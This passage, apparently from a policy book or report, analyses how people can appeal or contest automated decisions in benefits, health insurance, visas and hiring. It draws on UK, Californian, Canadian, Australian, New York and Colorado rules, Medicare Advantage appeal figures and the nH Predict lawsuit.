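Denise learns from her refusal letter that the program searched only two of the three documents she uploaded. She could send the agency the third, ask an officer to look again, apply to a tribunal or go to court. These routes differ in what they can change and what she has to show.

| Route | What it can change | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
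| Representations to the organisation | Nothing directly, but new facts may lead the organisation to think again | Her own account and any missing documents |
| Reconsideration by a person | The outcome, if the reviewer has authority to change it | The reasons for the decision, and facts that answer them |
| Formal internal review | The outcome, usually after a fresh look at the facts and the law | A request within the deadline, and any new evidence |
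| Tribunal that decides afresh | The outcome, because the tribunal can make its own decision | Evidence about her circumstances |
| Court that examines only legality | Whether the decision stands, after which the agency usually decides again | Evidence of a legal error, which may require knowing how the program works |

A tribunal that decides afresh has to settle whether Denise had special circumstances, which it can do without understanding the program. The hospital's letter is good evidence that she did. The man whose father was dying could win in the same way.

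A court would consider whether the agency acted lawfully. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, lists the grounds for finding a decision unlawful under American federal law, including that it is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's statutory powers or lacks substantial evidence. The man's lawyer would argue that the hospital test is unlawful. If the court agreed, it would normally send the claim back to the agency, where an officer could read his letter and lawfully refuse him again.

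The tribunal can give this man his $124 a fortnight, but its decision doesn't change the program, so the next tenant with a dying parent will also be refused. If the court declares the hospital test unlawful, the agency has to change the program for everyone, though the court can't give him the money. Neither route helps much when the law itself prescribes the formula, as it does for Australian aged care funding.

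### Britain's right of challenge

Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires four safeguards whenever an organisation makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* notes that the article isn't retroactive, so it doesn't cover a refusal made before 5 February 2026.

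The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance, distinguishes human intervention, which happens after a decision when the person asks for it, from the earlier human involvement that keeps a decision from being solely automated. An organisation therefore can't satisfy the right to intervention by spot-checking its own files. The reviewer should have the same kind of training and authority as someone who checks a decision beforehand, and should consider any new evidence the person sends, such as Denise's third document.

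The organisation must respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex or the person has made several. In three months Denise would miss six fortnightly payments, or $744. The draft doesn't tell organisations to hold off on an adverse decision in the meantime.

It also adds little under the right to contest. Organisations must have a process for challenges and tell people about it, but the ICO expects people will often use all three rights in a single complaint. The organisation that made the decision rules on the challenge. Someone who still disagrees can complain to the ICO, but this may achieve little. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics have accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and likened its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin". A benefit claimant can usually take the case to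 a tribunal, but a job applicant generally can't unless she alleges discrimination or some other specific wrong.

The safeguards don't apply when a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. An applicant therefore can't demand a review under Article 22C if a recruiter carefully considered her application but trusted a score based on someone else's record. She can still ask the employer to correct its data.

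### California lets businesses choose

California's regulations generally require businesses to let people opt out of automated decisions, in addition to giving them notice and access. But a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider what the person submits and have authority to change the decision. Separate exceptions cover some decisions about hiring, admissions, pay and the allocation of work.

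A person who opts out avoids the machine altogether, but has to do so before knowing whether they need to. A right to appeal can therefore catch more mistakes, even though an opt-out sounds stronger. Suppose a lender's software would refuse 400 of 1,000 applications, including 40 that it should accept. If 5 per cent of all applicants opt out, a human decides 50 applications, including about two that the software would have wrongly refused. If 10 per cent of those refused appeal instead, a human reviews 40 cases, including about four wrong refusals. That number would be higher if people with good cases were more likely to appeal.

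For most people, the right to appeal is therefore probably more useful than the right to opt out, provided the reviewer isn't inclined to agree with the software. It is a poor substitute for opting out when the decision can't wait. A tenant gains nothing by winning an appeal after the landlord has let the flat to someone else. The regulations would protect people better if they required both rights, but a business would then have to maintain a second process for people who opt out and a third for those who appeal.

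### Four million refusals

The largest set of figures on appeals comes from American health insurance. About half of the people covered by Medicare, the federal programme for older people and some disabled people, belong to private Medicare Advantage plans. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must approve treatment before it will pay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by a health policy research organisation, gives the official numbers, from which the approximate ones below follow:

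| Medicare Advantage in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Prior authorization decisions | 52.8 million |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million |
| Refusals appealed (11.5%) | about 470,000 |
| Refusals overturned in full or in part (80.7% of appeals) | about 380,000 |
| Refusals left standing | about 3.7 million |

Patients and their doctors won four out of five appeals, yet more than 90 per cent of the refusals stood because hardly anyone appealed.

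In 2025, insurers overturned 67 per cent of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). This figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, which have 69 per cent of enrolment, so it doesn't show that appeals became less successful. The source gives no appeal rate for 2025 because insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they receive.

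Both sets of figures are evidence about how people use appeals. They don't show whether AI refuses more care than doctors do, because they mix refusals by people with refusals in which software played a part.

An appeals system can only correct the cases that reach it. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 10 per cent appeal and 80 per cent of those win, 80 refusals are corrected and 920 stand. Perfect reviewers would correct only 100. With reviewers who get 80 per cent right, 625 people would have to appeal for half of the refusals to be corrected. Such an agency would correct many more refusals by making it easier to appeal than by training its reviewers.

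### What a high success rate doesn't show

If 80 per cent of appeals succeed, the share of all refusals that are wrong may still be higher or lower than 80 per cent. In the table below, two insurers each refuse 1,000 requests and receive 100 appeals, and their reviewers make no mistakes.

| | Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals appealed | Right refusals appealed | Success rate | Wrong refusals left standing |
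|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people with a good case appeal | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20 |
| People appeal regardless of their case | 800 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 720 |

Appeals succeed at the same rate for both insurers, but the second makes eight times as many wrong refusals. An outsider who sees only the appeals knows only that 80 refusals were wrong and 20 were right, so the error rate could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent.

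To find out how often refusals are wrong, someone has to re-examine those that nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did something close to this in a 2022 report, using a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals from one week in June 2019. It found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should have been approved. In the same year, by KFF's count, more than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded. The gap between the two figures is very large, although they don't measure quite the same thing.

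Part of the gap comes from who appeals, and part probably comes from missing paperwork. If a doctor's office leaves out a scan and then sends it with the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the first request and to approve the second. The rules on appeals also matter. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal. In the two other markets that KFF studied, which have no such automatic step, insurers overturned 47 and 43 per cent of the refusals that were appealed.

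The success rate is still useful. The ICO sensibly advises organisations to look for faults in their systems if reviewers regularly change decisions. But a low success rate, or a small number of appeals, is no evidence that a system works.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate now leads a proposed class action over nH Predict, a tool built by the insurer's sister company naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*.

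The lawsuit alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed and that about 90 per cent of those appeals succeeded. If so, out of 10,000 refused patients, 20 appealed and 18 won. The 90 per cent figure is widely repeated as the tool's error rate, but these results are compatible with almost any error rate among the other 9,980 patients.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes decisions. A company spokesperson, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, called it a guide to the care a patient may need and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. But Potter cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and says that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is about five hours. Even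 if the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could not often have approved stays longer than predicted without offsetting them with shorter ones.

No court has yet decided which account is right. Federal Medicare law displaced several of the patients' claims under state law. The claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith survived because the plan's documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also disclose performance targets and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended how long care should last.

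The defendant does not have to disclose the tool's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it, because the judge did not think they mattered to a dispute about a broken promise. The patients could therefore win without anyone finding out whether the tool's predictions were accurate.

The case could still help people who never appealed. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one proposed measure of damages is the amount members overpaid for their insurance, which doesn't depend on whether they challenged a refusal. But the patients first need the court's permission to sue as a class, and they have until 31 December 2026 to ask for it. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than four years after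 it began.

### A clinician before the refusal

Several American states restrict automated refusals of health care rather than relying only on appeals. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A 2025 Texas law bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a refusal, even in part. Arizona's rule, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgement. Software can still help with approvals, where a mistake costs the insurer money but doesn't leave a patient without treatment.

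A check before the refusal has a large advantage over an appeal, because patients don't have to ask for it. If clinicians caught only 30 per cent of 1,000 wrong refusals, 300 patients would get their care straight away. If 10 per cent of the other 700 patients appealed, with the same 80 per cent success rate, another 56 refusals would be corrected.

The advantage disappears if the clinician signs without reviewing the claim. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that a system called PxDx let doctors at the insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Those doctors would satisfy a law that required only a doctor's decision. Arizona's wording is better because it requires individual review, which nobody can do in a second.

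These laws also mostly don't apply to Medicare Advantage, because federal law overrides state rules for its plans. Federal rules already require a physician or other suitable professional to review a refusal on medical grounds. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports that in June 2024, 19 Medicare Advantage organisations refused 12 per cent of requests for nursing facility care overall, but individual insurers refused from 0.4 to 23 per cent. Their patients may differ, but probably not enough to explain that range, so the review requirement seems to leave insurers a lot of discretion.

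### Designing for a challenge

Landau and colleagues use "contestability" for a person's ability to challenge a decision effectively, and argue that an agency must plan for it before choosing the technology. Their 17 recommendations are for American government systems that affect individuals, including those that only support an official's decision. A score can still settle the outcome in such cases, as it did in the SCHUFA case.

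Some recommendations concern the period before anyone gets a decision. The agency should announce that it is considering a system, so that advocates can object to the design before it harms many people. It should involve the people affected, including those who have trouble with English or official forms, and use real cases to test the process for challenging decisions. Nobody in the test should end up worse off than under the old system. The agency should also keep the option of abandoning the system, however much it has spent.

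Once the system is running, people need to know what they must show to win a challenge. The program's criteria must not replace the legal test, so a patient who has to show "medical necessity" can rely on facts the program didn't use. The same principle would let the man whose father was dying argue his full case. Contracts should prevent suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. Such a term could have spared Houston's teachers their dispute over a secret formula.

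The hardest recommendation to follow is that the same inputs must produce the same decision when someone challenges it. This is easy with written rules, as long as the agency keeps old versions. It is much harder with language models, because their answers vary and suppliers retire old versions. An agency can save the input, output and settings, which proves what happened in one case but not how often the same input would produce that result. Landau and colleagues accept that some techniques may not allow people to contest decisions, and say agencies shouldn't use them where people need to be able to do so. Taken literally, this would exclude many current language models from deciding claims, though not from helping people write appeals.

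The recommendations have no legal force. Landau and colleagues wanted binding federal standards that built on a 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Why review bodies struggle

Good design doesn't help if the reviewer can't use it. In a doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice*, Alshehri (2025) examined documents from British courts, tribunals and ombudsmen and identified three obstacles to review: a lack of transparency, gaps in regulation and a lack of expertise. A study of documents can show what kinds of problem arise, but not how often they change the result.

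Missing records hurt challenges to the system itself the most. If the agency didn't log that Denise's third upload failed, she can still win by sending the document again, but her lawyer can't show that the same fault affected other people. A court reviewing legality depends even more on the agency's records, because it generally doesn't gather new facts.

Expertise matters in fewer cases than one might expect. A tribunal member can read a hospital letter without knowing statistics, but judging whether a risk score discriminates does require them, and a claimant without money can't hire a statistician to explain the score. Landau and colleagues recommend special training for the officials and administrative judges who hear appeals. A shared panel of independent experts would probably achieve more, since a judge who sees one such case a year will soon forget the training.

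Gaps in jurisdiction are harder to fix. A tribunal can usually review only decisions made under particular statutes, so it may be able to reverse the refusal of a benefit but not the fraud flag that led to it. An ombudsman can investigate the whole system but can usually only recommend changes, which the agency may reject. A person harmed by both a private company's score and a public agency's decision may have to complain to two bodies, neither of which can examine both.

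### Who should have to ask?

One objection to more generous appeals is that they use up the time and money that automation was supposed to save. Suppose the rent supplement agency refuses 300 claims a day, 10 per cent of those people ask for a review and each review takes an hour. The agency would need five officers, each spending six hours a day on reviews. If every refused claimant asked for a review, it would need 50. This is now plausible because a language model can draft an appeal in a minute.

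A proper 12-minute check of all 300 refusals before they went out would take ten officers a total of 60 hours. That is twice the staff time the reviews take, but the checks would cover ten times as many people. The agency could then expect fewer appeals, though some would still be needed, because an officer who has only the file can't know what the claimant left out.

American courts weigh such costs using the constitutional test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A court considers what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much an extra procedure would reduce that risk, and weighs these against the government's interests, including cost. A family that can't pay the rent therefore has a stronger claim to an early hearing than someone waiting for a small refund. The Supreme Court had already held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a welfare agency must offer a hearing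 before it stops payments. In *Mathews* it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing later.

Suspending an adverse decision until the review is over protects people from the effects of the delay. Suppose 100 tenants appeal against losing $124 a fortnight, the reviews take six fortnights and 20 of the appeals fail. The agency will have paid those 20 tenants $14,880 that it may not get back. The other 80 will have kept $59,520 that they were entitled to. Some people would appeal hopeless cases to keep the money coming, but the agency can limit that cost by deciding faster.

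Suspending a decision while someone challenges it works particularly well for debts, because an agency that waits to collect a valid debt loses only time. If Robodebt had paused recovery whenever someone objected, many people would have kept their tax refunds. Suspension helps less with a new claim like Denise's, where there is no payment to continue, and it doesn't help a rejected job applicant once someone else has the job.

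Correcting similar cases automatically would help the 920 people who don't appeal or don't win. If Denise's appeal reveals that the website loses every third document, the agency can search for everyone who uploaded three or more and rerun their claims. The UK government has done this on a large scale for an error that no algorithm caused. After the High Court in London ruled in 2017 that restrictions on a disability benefit were unlawful, ministers announced a review of about 1.6 million claims and expected up to 220,000 people to receive more. Such a review takes years by hand, but an agency with complete records of what a program did could find most of the affected cases in a day. The agency should correct only errors that hurt people, because otherwise claimants will have reason to fear that a neighbour's appeal could reduce their own benefits.

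A search can't find facts that nobody recorded. If the man whose father was dying wins, the agency can't look up other tenants who were caring for a parent, because the program didn't record this. But the agency does have a list of everyone it refused for lateness, and it could write to them and ask.

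## Who checks the system as a whole?

Before an agency can write to everyone it refused for lateness, somebody has to notice that the refusals share a cause. Officers and tribunals mostly see one case at a time, so they may never notice. Suppose a visa program misreads the travel history of some people who have renewed their passports, and so wrongly refuses 200 of 40,000 applicants a year. A tribunal that corrects one of these refusals has no reason to suspect the other 199.

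Enough random checks would find the fault. If a share *p* of all files contains an error, the chance that a sample of *n* files includes at least one is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Here *p* is 0.005, so a sample of 100 files has a 39 per cent chance of including an affected applicant, and a sample of 600 has a 95 per cent chance. Checking 600 files at 12 minutes each would take 120 hours, compared with 8,000 hours for all 40,000.

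Some faults show up only when someone compares results across many files. If the program refuses 12 per cent of applicants from one country and 6 per cent of applicants with similar records from another, each refusal may still look defensible on its own.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system before they start using it. The directive is a government policy that took effect in 2019 and was last amended on 24 June 2025. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to meet the amended version, according to Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*.

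The Directive covers about 97 institutions, though not the tax agency. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to any system that replaces or assists an official's judgement in an administrative decision. This includes systems that only produce a score, summary or recommendation, even if an officer makes the final decision. Simple rules-based programs can also count, which makes the Directive wider in this respect than the EU AI Act. The Directive excludes programs that only do calculations or apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. A test like this should have covered Robodebt's income averaging, because no statute prescribed it, but a department that saw averaging as just a calculation could have excluded it.

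The department fills in a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers about risk add up to a raw score of at most 169 points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official description of the questionnaire, gives the maximum for each area. The last column is for an invented tool that scores visitor visa applications, approves the best 25,000 of 40,000 a year by itself and sends the rest to officers.

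| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Visa tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact on people | 20 | 52 | 26 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 28 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 91 |

The visa tool has 91 of 169 points, or 54 per cent, which puts it in the third of four levels. The level determines what the department must do:

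| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice | Plain-language notice | Same as level I | Notice that also points to a published explanation | Same as level III |
| Explanation | Published account of how the system works | Also individual reasons for any refusal | Same as level II | Same as level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with separate reports |
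| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Approval to launch | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The peer review row follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The rows on notice, explanation, the final decision and approval show what the government proposed in its 2024 consultation draft of the amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a human decision at the upper two levels. The draft added that, at those levels, people must review the system's output for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override it. At the lower levels, they only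 carry out quality checks and can step in.

### A visa tool on the border between two levels

At level III, the visa tool can't approve anyone by itself, so officers also have to decide the 25,000 routine applications. At 12 minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours a year, which gives the department a strong reason to want level II.

The department can lower the visa tool's score by doing well on the other 41 questions, which cover measures such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. If it earns at least 62 of the 77 points available for these measures, or 80 per cent, the questionnaire deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. A department with 61 points gets no deduction. With the deduction, the visa tool's raw score falls from 91 points to 77, or 46 per cent, which is low enough for the tool to be allowed to decide alone.

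Some of these measures, such as testing the data for bias, make wrong refusals less likely. Others, such as consulting more people or protecting privacy better, are worth having but don't make the visa tool better at judging applications. It seems odd that a department can use them to earn part of its exemption from having a human decide.

A worse flaw is that a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so it can lower its risk score by not finding out. If the visa team doesn't know the answers to a few questions worth seven points in total, its score falls from 91 to 84, just under 50 per cent, and the tool drops to level II without any deduction. Scoring unknown answers as the highest risk would give departments a reason to investigate.

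Peer reviewers are supposed to catch such problems. They must confirm the level and resolve any discrepancies before going further. But a system that wrongly ends up at level I gets no peer review.

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), sets itself stricter limits than the Directive does. In *The Computer Says So*, a comparison of immigration systems, the British human rights lawyer Schwarzmann (2024) reports that IRCC bars tools that automate refusals or whose results nobody can explain. The Directive would let a level II tool refuse visas, provided applicants got reasons. IRCC's rule is better for applicants because a program that can only approve can't wrongly turn anyone away, though it could still leave some people waiting much longer than others.

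### What departments have published

A peer review under the Directive is mainly a review of documents. The guide tells reviewers to assess the supporting papers "without necessarily replicating the outputs", and suggests allowing one to three months. Reviewers should have at least five years' relevant experience, or equivalent education, and declare any conflict of interest. If publishing the full review would raise security, privacy or intellectual property problems, the department may publish a summary instead. It doesn't have to publish its response to the review.

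IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for a tool that sorts visitors' applications to extend their stay includes a peer review summary by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency. The agency is outside IRCC, as the guide recommends, but still part of the federal government. Such a reviewer can spot missing bias tests or a weak appeals process, but would probably miss the passport fault in the earlier example because it would not appear in the documents.

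Another assessment by IRCC (2023) used an older version of the questionnaire, scoring a tool at 52 points and placing it at level II. The department scored 35 points for protective measures but received no deduction, so the deduction isn't automatic.

It is harder to find out how many departments assess everything they should. Nearly half of the published assessments concern IRCC's systems, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. IRCC may automate more decisions than other departments, or it may comply more often.

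The government's AI register, which opened in November 2025, doesn't settle this. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems on it, from 42 institutions, and found that 86 per cent were for internal use. Such systems can still fall under the Directive, because an officer who decides visas with the help of a score is an internal user too. The entries describe in detail what the technology does but give little information about how much freedom staff have to disagree with it, what training they get or how uncertain the results are. Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes systems visible without helping people to contest them.

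The 2025 amendments addressed some of these weaknesses. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the changes. The draft required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and to use these records to find faults. It also required a senior official to approve a summary of how the system met the rules and send it to the Treasury Board's staff before launch. Records of overrides would be particularly useful. If officers keep overriding the visa tool for people with new passports, the department can find the fault without waiting for a tribunal.

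Enforcement remains internal. The Treasury Board can act against a department that breaks the rules, but it is part of the government that wants the savings.

### Australia's promised framework

The royal commission on Robodebt wanted checks from outside the department. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services (recommendation 17.1). People affected would have a clear way to seek review. Departments would state on their websites that they use automated decisions and explain in plain language how the process works. They would also publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them.

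Recommendation 17.2 was to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would examine the technology, fairness, bias and how easily people can use the service. Such a body could have made a difference to Robodebt because, with access to all the tribunal rulings against income averaging, it could have reported the pattern to Parliament.

The government accepted both recommendations but has not implemented them, according to Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The word "consider" allows the government to say that it is still considering. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the aged care department had complied with neither.

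On 7 September 2026 Chaney introduced a bill to put both recommendations into law. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would apply one standard to the whole federal government. Agencies would have to disclose where they automate decisions, let a person override the system in high-risk cases, and offer a fast review. With a general law, Parliament would not have to repair each system after complaints arrive, as it tried to do with aged care. Much would depend on who classifies decisions as high-risk, because an agency that classifies its own systems has the same incentive as the Canadian visa team.

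Chaney says more than 80 per cent of the people she surveyed are uncomfortable with the government using automated systems to make decisions about them. People who answer a politician's survey are rarely typical, so the figure is weak evidence of national opinion. The bill's bigger difficulty is that it can't pass the House of Representatives without the government's support.

The government is still preparing its own framework. It consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* summarises the results. The department received 41 submissions and 20 survey responses. Participants wanted agencies to assess risks before launch, monitor systems afterwards and allow only limited exemptions, such as for national security. No survey respondent wanted looser rules for machines than for people. These views are close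 to what the royal commission recommended in 2023.

### Can an ordinary person find out?

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the OAIC, tested how open agencies already are. In October 2025 its staff searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions, much as a member of the public might. This is what they found in the information that agencies must publish about their work:

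| What the agency published | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Stated that it uses automated decision-making | 4 |
| Mentioned the subject but did not confirm any use | 9 |
| Did not mention it | 10 |
| Total | 23 |

Even the four that disclosed their use were unclear about how they used it. None of the 23 had published a policy on automated decisions.

The other 19 agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency with the authority to automate may not use it. The OAIC did not ask them whether they did, but it found outside evidence, such as media reports, that two of them were probably using automation. The share of users that disclosed it could therefore be as high as four of six, if only those two of the 19 automate decisions, or as low as four of 23, if all 19 do. The review was meant to expose this problem, that a member of the public can't tell which agencies use automation.

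The OAIC also pointed to a little-known protection in the Freedom of Information Act. An agency must not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage had they known about the rule. Suppose Denise's agency never published its hospital test, and a tenant who had been in hospital didn't mention it because he thought only his income mattered. He could argue that he would have sent the hospital's letter if he had known about the test. This argument wouldn't help a tenant who had never been in hospital, because knowing about the test would not have changed his position.

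From 10 December 2026, agencies also have to describe such programs in their privacy policies. The OAIC could repeat its search in 2027 to see whether this more explicit duty has made agencies' websites clearer.

Britain has a standard form for this kind of disclosure, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each record starts with a short description of the tool for the general public, followed by details of who is responsible for it, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what risks the department has identified. The government made the records compulsory for central departments in 2024, by policy, not statute. A parliamentary committee counted only 33 records in January 2025, but the register had passed 100 by November. Departments can evidently produce the records when ministers and MPs press them.

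The department that uses a tool writes the record, so a fault it doesn't know about won't appear there. A register also describes tools without listing the cases they were used in. Schwarzmann, who represents migrants, wrote in 2024 that none of her clients had been told that such a tool played a part in their case. A lawyer who finds the right record can at least ask whether the Home Office used the tool on her client, but most applicants have no lawyer with time to search.

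### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. Suppose it selects 150 of 500 men (30 per cent) and 105 of 500 women (21 per cent). The "impact ratio" for women is the lower rate divided by the higher, 21/30 = 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. The employer can publish the 0.7 ratio and keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

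The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool chooses good candidates. A program that picked names at random would score close to 1 for every group. And the audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

Few employers seem to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover only tools whose output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. An employer can decide that its tool merely assists a recruiter and publish nothing, and outsiders can't check that decision.

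The city was in a better position to check but did little. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared not to comply. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

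Waiting for complaints was a poor plan. A rejected candidate who never got the notice doesn't know a tool was involved, so the employers that break the law most completely are the least likely to attract a complaint.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. Companies that used AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a programme to manage risks and assess each system's impact every year. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees would have been exempt from some of these duties if they did not train the system on their own data.

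The law was supposed to start in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June after companies objected to the cost. In May 2026, the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps notices, explanations and an opportunity for human review after an adverse decision, but drops the yearly assessments and the general duty of care.

The legislators thus kept the protections that people must invoke themselves and removed those that would have worked without a complaint. This is much cheaper for the companies. But it might be that few people ask for a review, as with the insurers' refusals, and a company might treat each request as an isolated mistake.

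### Regulators who ask first

European data protection authorities plan a joint action on automated recruitment for 2027. In these yearly actions, national authorities choose one subject, ask many organisations similar questions or open investigations, and combine their findings. For their 2024 action on people's right to see their own data, 32 authorities gathered answers from 1,185 organisations.

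Recruitment is a good choice because most of the British employers the ICO dealt with had misjudged whether they were making automated decisions. These employers were unlikely to report themselves, and the applicants they rejected couldn't have known.

A questionnaire alone would have the same weakness as Canada's, because employers would be describing their own systems. The authorities would learn more by asking each employer for logs from one recent vacancy. They could then see how long recruiters had low-ranked applications open, and whether any of those applicants got an interview.

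### Paperwork and tests

Critics of audit duties fear that organisations will fill in forms, pay a friendly auditor and change nothing. The evidence above partly supports this concern. Canadian departments may lower their score by leaving questions unanswered, and New York employers can publish a bad result and keep using the same system.

Checks on real cases have exposed serious faults, as in Michigan's review of its fraud findings, the US inspector general's sample of insurers' refusals and Amsterdam's trial on live applications. Forms are a poor way to find out whether a program gets cases right, but they can still be useful. For example, a department that must describe its appeals process before launch may notice that it doesn't have one.

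Cost is a more serious objection for small organisations, because an audit costs much the same however few people the tool assesses. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer with 50,000 applicants a year pays 40 cents per applicant, and one with 50 pays $400. Few small employers could justify that, and many would stop using the software or ignore the law.

The supplier could pay for one audit and share it with all its customers. New York's rules allow something like this, since an audit can pool data from several employers. But the result depends on how each employer uses the scores:

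| Cut-off score for an interview | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 54% | 0.9 |
| 80 | 20% | 12% | 0.6 |

If the auditor tests the tool with a cut-off of 60, an employer that interviews only people who score above 80 gets a reassuring report even though the tool is biased at that higher cut-off. The employer couldn't discover the bias from its own records either, because with 25 male and 25 female applicants, it would expect to interview five men and three women, a difference that could easily be chance.

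The law could require suppliers to publish results for a range of cut-offs, using pooled data from all their customers. A small employer would then only have to look up its own cut-off and keep a record of it. Large employers and public agencies have enough cases to test their own results, and they should also have to re-examine a random sample of decisions, which for the visa program would be the 600 files.
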